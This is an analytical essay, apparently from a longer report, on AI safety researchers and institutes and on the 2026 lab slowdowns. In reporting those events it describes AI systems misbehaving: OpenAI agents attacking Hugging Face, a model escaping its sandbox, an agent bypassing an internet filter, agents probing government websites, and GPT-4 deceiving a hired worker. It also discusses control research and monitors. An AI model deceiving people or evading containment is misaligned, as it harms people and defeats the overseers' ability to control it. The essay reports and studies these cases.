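Superalignment shows how safety researchers can lend respectability to a lab that does not listen to them. OpenAI could advertise its 20% promise for months before the public learned that the company had not kept it. During that time, OpenAI benefited more from Sutskever's and Leike's reputations than they did from its promise.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and Kolter's committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's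 safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

This is about as much as one person can do to avoid lending a company false credibility. Christiano may also strengthen the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second director independent of the company's board that OpenAI had promised Delaware it would have within a year. Still, people who never read his statement may conclude that OpenAI is fairly safe because such a worried expert agreed to join.

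Defenders of staying can reply that a good reputation gives a researcher leverage. Leike's resignation damaged OpenAI partly because his presence had reassured people. But a company will fear a resignation only if it believes the researcher might leave and explain why. A researcher who has privately decided to stay whatever happens has little leverage and still makes the company look good.

### Speeding up the race

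The more serious objection to Anthropic is that a careful lab adds another strong competitor to the race. When it releases a better model, other labs have a reason to hurry. It also attracts worried researchers who might otherwise have avoided this work. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, and his work there helped make its models more capable. He still thinks the company's safety efforts are genuine, but doubts that any company can build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

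Anthropic's main reply is that it starts a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and the others might have written such frameworks anyway. Competitors may also follow Anthropic in the other direction. If the lab with the strongest reputation for safety gives up its pledge to pause, its competitors will find it easier to weaken their own rules.

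Whether a careful lab reduces risk by joining the race to superintelligence depends on its chance of winning, how much it makes other companies hurry, and how careful it stays. Suppose that without a careful lab, the first company to build superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab then joins and everyone hurries, so the risk rises to 24% if another company wins but is only 12% if the careful lab wins. Joining reduces the overall risk if the careful lab has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. But if competition makes the careful lab cut corners until its own risk is 20%, it would have to be certain of winning just to keep the overall risk at 20%.

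The numbers are invented, but they show why the change to Anthropic's framework matters so much to this argument. The founders' case depends on Anthropic staying considerably more careful than its competitors under pressure. Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is some evidence against that, though it may still be the most careful of the frontier labs.

The labs' own decisions would provide better evidence. Labs could publish how often safety staff asked for a delay, how often managers agreed and how long each delay lasted. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how Kolter's committee used its powers. A high rate of agreement would prove little by itself, because staff may ask only for delays they expect to get. If a lab let a competitor overtake it because its own safeguards were not ready, that would be much stronger evidence that its safety staff have real influence.

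The effect on the race is harder to measure, since labs release models so often that almost any launch follows a competitor's. It would help to know whether competitors adopt Anthropic's expensive safeguards or only publish similar documents. The four outside groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are examining its safeguards from inside the company and may be able to check this there.

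## Public offices and independent institutes

Some researchers prefer to judge the labs from outside. They have taken posts with governments or the United Nations, or founded their own institutes, where no lab can fire them for what they say. But they usually need a lab's permission to study its newest models, and they cannot stop a lab from releasing a model.

### Bengio's report for governments

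Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the year he began to warn about losing control of AI. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the report's advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat (International AI Safety Report, press release).

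The panel members comment on the text but cannot veto it. According to the full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of over 30 people prepared drafts, and outside specialists checked the early ones. Senior researchers, civil-society organisations, companies and the panel then reviewed the combined draft. The writers accepted the comments they found appropriate and kept full discretion over the content. Governments have more power over the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. Bengio's procedure is quicker and avoids diplomatic haggling, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings.

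The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages and records disagreement among its contributors about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They largely agree that AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated, that there is much more evidence for several risks, and that companies' risk management is improving but still insufficient. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for officials, who may entrench useless rules if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

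Bengio also campaigns for his own views, so a sceptic might suspect the report of favouring them. He tries to keep the two roles separate. The report makes no policy recommendations, and when he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he was speaking as a researcher, not as the chair. The choice of contributors offers more reassurance. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. Another senior adviser, Thomas Dietterich, accused the AI Impacts surveys of a slant towards doom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the draft. They had no more power than the panel to change it, but they could point out errors about their own products.

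A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way of regaining it. In July, five months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the attack doesn't refute the conclusion, but a minister who had read only the report would have been badly prepared for it. The report's team has tried to address this problem with shorter updates. The second, from November 2025, noted that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, and that it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

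The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, so the government with the most influence over frontier labs has no nominee on the panel.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second advisory body in 2025. Its 40 members assess AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reported that the members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

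The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Newsday reported that the American delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "non-transparent way" of choosing the members. The UN's secretary-general answered that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The first objection seems exaggerated, because the panel only writes reports and has no authority over AI.

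In March the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva a few days later, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The next report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027.

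The panel's warning closely resembles the finding of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio leads both bodies and both review much of the same research, which makes the agreement weaker confirmation. The UN panel's advantage is its membership. Many countries have no frontier lab or testing institute, and they may trust a body they voted for more than one with its secretariat in London.

### Irving and the British institute

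Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Safety Institute, where he started in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In the profile *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that labs could not easily put safety before economic pressure, even if they wanted to. He gave a second reason in *Why I joined AISI*, saying that coordination between the labs and the rest of society was important and under-resourced.

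The institute grew out of a government taskforce with an initial £100 million, far more than any other country spent on such a body. It tests advanced models, studies their risks and advises ministers. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that, in his first few days there, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments so that the technical details would be right. Sixteen companies agreed to these commitments in May 2024 and promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. This is a well-documented case of a researcher's advice reaching an international text, though Irving claims to have influenced only the wording. He says most of the institute's advice happens behind the scenes.

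His first project was on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A lab might argue that its model cannot help a terrorist because a filter blocks every dangerous answer. The institute's testers would then try to get past the filter.

According to OpenAI, the institute began trying to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering fixes. The testing improved the safeguards, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the products, and both came out that summer.

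The same method doesn't work for risks that have not appeared yet. When the institute began researching how to contain an AI that works against its developers, no lab had defences for it to attack, so one team of its researchers built simulated defences and another tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor what their agents do. Irving welcomed this but did not claim credit for it, and other groups had been working on similar ideas.

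No British law requires companies to give the institute access to their models. Labs cooperate partly because the testers know things the labs don't, including secrets about weapons and cyberattacks, and partly because refusing would look bad. Neither reason is a strong guarantee of full cooperation. A lab in a hurry can offer a week of access instead of a month and still say that the government tested its model.

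Irving announced in spring 2026 that he would leave the institute for family reasons and return to California, but would continue to advise it. He called it his favourite job so far and wrote that friction with the rest of government had fallen as the institute produced results.

### Christiano and the American institute

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Irving at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his mandate as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks. Congress had allowed the institute up to $10 million for its first year.

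OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards, and published their results. Christiano had shown that two small public bodies could get unreleased models from competing companies within months of asking.

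The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute without a law that fixed its purpose, so President Trump's officials could redirect it without asking Congress. In June 2025 they renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson reported in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that its focus had moved away from overall safety and that it was now supposed to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards.

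The centre kept testing models but has struggled to keep a leader. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the administration abandoned a plan in April 2026 to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director. Chris Fall became director but resigned after about three months, leaving the centre without permanent leadership, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Christiano has moved to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit.

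The British institute has been more stable. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Its alignment research expanded after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, even though the new name suggests more attention to crime and hostile states.

### The chairs of the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI but leaves many details open. For instance, it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how often or by what tests. The European Commission had a code of practice drawn up to fill these gaps and chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the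 European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright.

The chairs published their first draft in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025, after comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they do have to obey the AI Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while companies that refuse to sign have to persuade regulators in some other way. This gives the chairs' wording some force that an open letter lacks.

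Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Among other things, they committed to recording serious incidents systematically and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026, so there is still little evidence of how signatories behave when compliance is expensive.

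At least four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs (Bengio, Schaake, Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani) also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Few people know both the science and the policy, and it helps if those who write the rules have also reviewed the evidence. But if this small group shares a mistake, they could carry it from the evidence review into the rules without anyone catching it.

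### Institutes outside government

Bengio, Irving and Ilya Sutskever are among the best-known researchers to have founded organisations since 2022. Beth Barnes, who tested models for dangerous abilities after leaving OpenAI, is less famous but has probably influenced the labs as much as they have. The funding figures below are the publicly known ones and come from different years.

| | METR | Safe Superintelligence | LawZero | Resolution |
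|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded by** | Beth Barnes | Ilya Sutskever and two partners | Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Irving and colleagues |
| **Start** | 2022, independent since 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| **Legal form** | nonprofit | company | nonprofit | nonprofit |
| **Known funding** | about $17 million pledged in 2024 | about $3 billion by April 2025 | about $30 million at launch | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
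| **Main work** | testing models and investigating incidents | building superintelligence | AI without goals of its own | theory of alignment, with AI doing much of the research |

### METR's tests

Barnes began her tests at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. Her team examined an early version of GPT-4 before its release and found that it could not copy itself and gather resources without help. But in one exercise it claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The team became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

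METR is best known for measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. The measure caught on because officials can understand it without knowing anything about AI. Bengio and colleagues also describe progress this way, writing that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

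Barnes's team also helped create a standard by proposing in 2023 that companies say in advance which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic's framework followed that September, and eight months later the Seoul Commitments turned the idea into something governments expected. In 2026, however, METR could do nothing to stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

METR does not accept payment from companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to their models. This access comes with conditions. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information about the model, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this, so readers could at least take it into account. METR also depends on lab employees who are willing to talk to it. OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main contact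 for the Hugging Face investigation, and his successor may well answer METR's questions in less detail.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero because he thinks the labs are building the wrong kind of system by training agents to pursue goals, which gives the agents a reason to resist being switched off. LawZero wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would only explain and predict. It would keep several possible explanations of what it observes, weight each by how well it fits the evidence, and answer questions with a probability.

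Such a system could supervise an agent. For example, an agent at a hospital might ask to run a command that would speed up the patient database. The Scientist AI estimates a 90% probability that the command only clears temporary files and a 10% probability that it also touches patient records, in which case the chance of serious harm is 50%. The total risk is 5%, so if the hospital accepts at most 0.1%, the system blocks the command. The system has no goals that misreporting the risk would serve.

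LawZero's method faces at least two serious objections. First, a supervisor has to understand the effects of an action about as well as the agent does, so LawZero must keep up with labs that have vastly more computing power. Second, a very good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, because someone only has to ask it repeatedly which action would most probably make them rich and then carry out the answers. LawZero could forbid this use of its system, but a competitor that copied the method might allow it.

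LawZero's first $30 million came from philanthropic organisations including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. In January 2026 LawZero announced a board led by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They are better placed to protect LawZero's mission than to judge its mathematics. LawZero does not seem to have shown yet that a Scientist AI works at close to the scale of a frontier model. Until it does, the optimism Bengio expressed in January rests mainly on theory, and labs have little reason to change what they build.

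### Resolution and the case for theory

When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most useful safety research had to happen inside a lab, close to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take". In his view, the labs' safety teams have settled on a narrow range of methods, partly through groupthink, and nobody knows whether those methods will be enough.

He and six colleagues from the British institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, announced their own organisation in June 2026. Clark (2026) covered the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's first name, Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders renamed it two weeks later because a friend's company already had that name. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

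According to Resolution, labs mostly react to problems as they find them. A model may behave well in tests, it says, but labs have no principled reason to expect the same on a long task in the real world. Resolution is looking for such reasons. One line of research is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Theorists can sometimes prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate. But the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, so researchers who study debate need help from those who study learning. Irving put both groups in one organisation for this reason.

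The founders admit that every one of their approaches could fail. They also rely on AI to do much of the research, and say they are not confident that this will work in time. Irving told Tom Reed, a podcast host, that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so Resolution may reach its planned size about when its results are due. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, written by a member of that team, says the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical research. Irving also thinks governments should slow the AI race now.

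The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them better access to models, but decided against it partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only proof that alignment is hard, they want to be free to announce it loudly. This is a good reason, supported by the experience of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. But as an independent institute, they may not get access to the newest models. The founders expect labs to hold some of these back for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. In some cases a lab may not be allowed to decide alone whether to share a model.

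### Sutskever's company

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI. He said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 the company sold nothing, but investors had valued it at $32 billion.

Because Safe Superintelligence is a company, Sutskever could raise about a hundred times as much as Bengio did for LawZero. But its investors presumably expect their money back, which they can get only if he builds something very powerful. He has published almost nothing about how he would make it safe, and no outside body is known to be checking. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might release systems gradually after all, so that people could see what was coming. This may be wiser than his original plan, but it would expose the company to the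 pressure he wanted to avoid. For the public, the company is another competitor in the race and requires even more trust in its founder than Anthropic does.

### Money and movement between the sides

Resolution's $160 million grant is very large for a safety nonprofit but tiny compared with the labs' spending. Bengio and colleagues mention Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which has pledges of $500 billion over four years. At that rate, the grant would cover about 11 hours of spending. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those data centres will serve customers, and theorists don't need them. The funding gap matters more for LawZero, which will eventually have to train large models, and for hiring. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit levels but cannot match the shares frontier labs offer.

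The money also comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was one of LawZero's first funders and is Resolution's only initial funder, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Confirming the grant took only six weeks from the first conversation. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this influenced any research. But if one foundation changes its mind about which risks matter, several institutes could run short of money in the same year.

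Resolution hopes for more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich through Anthropic's stock-market listing. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, over 150 times Resolution's grant, to causes that include making society more resilient to AI. Lab money already supports some public projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the British institute created. The grant pays for work that might otherwise not happen. But the staff of a nonprofit that depends on the labs' wealth would know that it would lose income if it persuaded a government to halt the labs' most profitable work.

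People move easily between public bodies and AI labs. Matt Clifford helped to build the taskforce that became the British institute. In 2026 he took a full-time job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder, and resigned from ARIA days later after concerns about a conflict of interest, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody has accused him of doing anything improper. Such moves can help, since a lab that employs former officials may better understand what a regulator needs. But a tester who hopes to work for a lab in two years has a reason to be lenient with it now, and banning such moves would make it harder to recruit testers.

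Irving took several colleagues from the British institute's alignment team with him when he left, though not to a lab. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be worsening the shortage for others. A government can replace a chief scientist, but it will find it harder to replace a whole group that knows the field, especially when a nonprofit across the Atlantic pays more.

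## The 2026 employee statement and the companies' slowdowns

In 2026 no government testing body or independent institute had the power to stop a lab from training its next model, but the people who built the models could put pressure on their employers. In July more than 1,100 of them signed a statement about slowing AI development. By the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their training. It is unclear how much the statement contributed, because OpenAI had also had several security incidents, researchers had resigned with public warnings, and Anthropic had sold shares on the stock market.

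### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that AI could greatly improve the future but that nobody could count on this. They said that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They thought that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*).

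One such tool might let inspectors confirm that a foreign data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. A conditional promise to slow down needs something like this, because each side has to see what the other is doing.

The signers of Pacing the Frontier wanted tools for slowing down AI development in case that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 pause letter had asked for a halt within days and set a limit, so anyone could see that the labs ignored it. A company could endorse Pacing the Frontier and still start its largest training run the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by the day after its release, according to Mowshowitz.

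A copy of the list saved on GitHub the day it opened (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. About 86% of them had therefore signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers recruited most signers privately, as the Future of Life Institute did for its most prominent signers in 2023.

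The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Few Anthropic employees probably feared punishment for signing, since their chief executive had signed too. Still, nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names. Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the statement, or wanted to avoid publicity.

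The statement was a weak signal of sincerity but more useful as information. Google and OpenAI employees who had backed Anthropic against the Pentagon that spring could reveal only their own intentions, whereas each lab could also learn from this list what some of its rivals' leaders thought. That matters if a lab would slow down once it believed the others wanted to as well. Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years, partly because it proved that so many insiders would support such a request.

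### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI already had a strong reason to slow down, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face about two weeks before the statement came out. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also attributes the pause to security and alignment concerns.

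The pause was fairly limited. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and developers reward the behaviour they want. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic made a similar move that month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

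In September OpenAI stopped more of its work. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted a chatbot on the internet, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. It would resume training only when confident that it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's later *People must remain in control of the future* fits the Press Trust's version better, because it also mentions a model that gained unauthorised access to the internet.

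OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders cannot measure that disadvantage, but the claim is plausible because competitors kept training. The disadvantage may have been smaller than usual because OpenAI was short of chips, and chips that are not training a new model can often serve customers instead. Earlier that month, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

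### Amodei's essay of 12 September

By then the leaders of both companies were talking openly about slowing down. Bloomberg reported on 11 September, according to Siddiqui, that Sam Altman had told an all-hands meeting at OpenAI that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day, Amodei (2026) published his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei took his title from the employee statement and linked to it, but he did not give it as a reason for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face also helped change his mind. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months,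 and that every lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so. He did not mean that training should stop. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company immediately. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

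Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let itself be monitored. Any slowdown depended on others. The US government would have to exempt the labs from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they make. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States.

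Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not plan, deceive or hack well enough to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The argument has some merit, since researchers can now examine real cases of deception instead of imagined ones. But it also conveniently justifies Anthropic's decision to race in 2023 as well as a slowdown in 2026. The signers of the pause letter had also wanted time to write shared safety protocols and set up regulators, which could have been done while models were still weak.

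Altman replied that he agreed, that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and that his company would also admit embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's proposal would do little to address Amodei's worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never reached the public. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) thought it rare for the major labs to agree on something so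 important, but noted that other pressures to go faster remained.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic kept the promise it could carry out alone. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* on the day of the essay, and a team from METR started work about a month later. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings without approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work. Anthropic promised not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

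This is an improvement on METR's test of GPT-5, for which OpenAI had to approve the report. An evaluator based at the lab can also check things that one with access only to a finished model cannot. For example, if a lab claims it stopped a training run as soon as a monitor raised an alarm, the evaluator can look up when the alarm went off and when the run ended.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists as evaluators SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had meanwhile signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, so using embedded evaluators now also fitted government policy. OpenAI has let in four outside groups.

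Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell, a security director quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and therefore leave some important things unreviewed. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, while METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation.

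Evaluators could make a slowdown possible, although they do not slow a lab down themselves. A lab that promises to hold back if its rivals do has to know whether they are keeping to that. Six people may be enough to confirm that a company has not started a large training run, since such a run uses thousands of chips for weeks, but they are much less likely to notice a flaw in one of many training environments.

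### The posts of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic went further than allowing outside observation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI and described what his company would do without one. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei stressed that the decision was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

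Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could provide in November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trained its sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that these would recover some of the lost time.

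Anthropic also introduced a trial waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The delay is small. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 30% faster than the old one did. During the 14-day wait, they do 14 days' work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 18.2. At the new speed, they make up the missing 4.2 days' work in a little over three days, so the rule delays progress by about three days per model. If a new model tripled the researchers' speed, the delay would be about nine days. The delay grows as self-improvement gets stronger, as it should, but it can never exceed two weeks per model. A lab close to full recursive self-improvement would need a much longer wait.

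A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an obedient AI could become hard to control if people no longer understood what it was doing. They wanted society to limit how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, with thresholds that a system could pass only once certain safeguards were in place, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains. They also wanted common standards so that a careful company would not lose out to a hasty one. OpenAI did not announce a new pause to match Anthropic's delay.

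Such thresholds need a way to measure intelligence. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity earlier in November, and Mowshowitz discusses the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model has a perplexity of ten, its predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors gauge the company's progress.

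His figures also show a weakness in the measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and scored about the same, because OpenAI had improved its models mostly in the later stages of training. A speed limit based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Still, Pachocki signed a request in July for technical tools for pacing, and four months later he offered one. This is probably the most direct connection between the statement and anything a lab has done since.

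### Which slowdowns needed the statement

The slowdowns differ in how much they could owe to the employees.

| Step | Reason the company gave | Would it have happened without the statement? |
|---|---|---|
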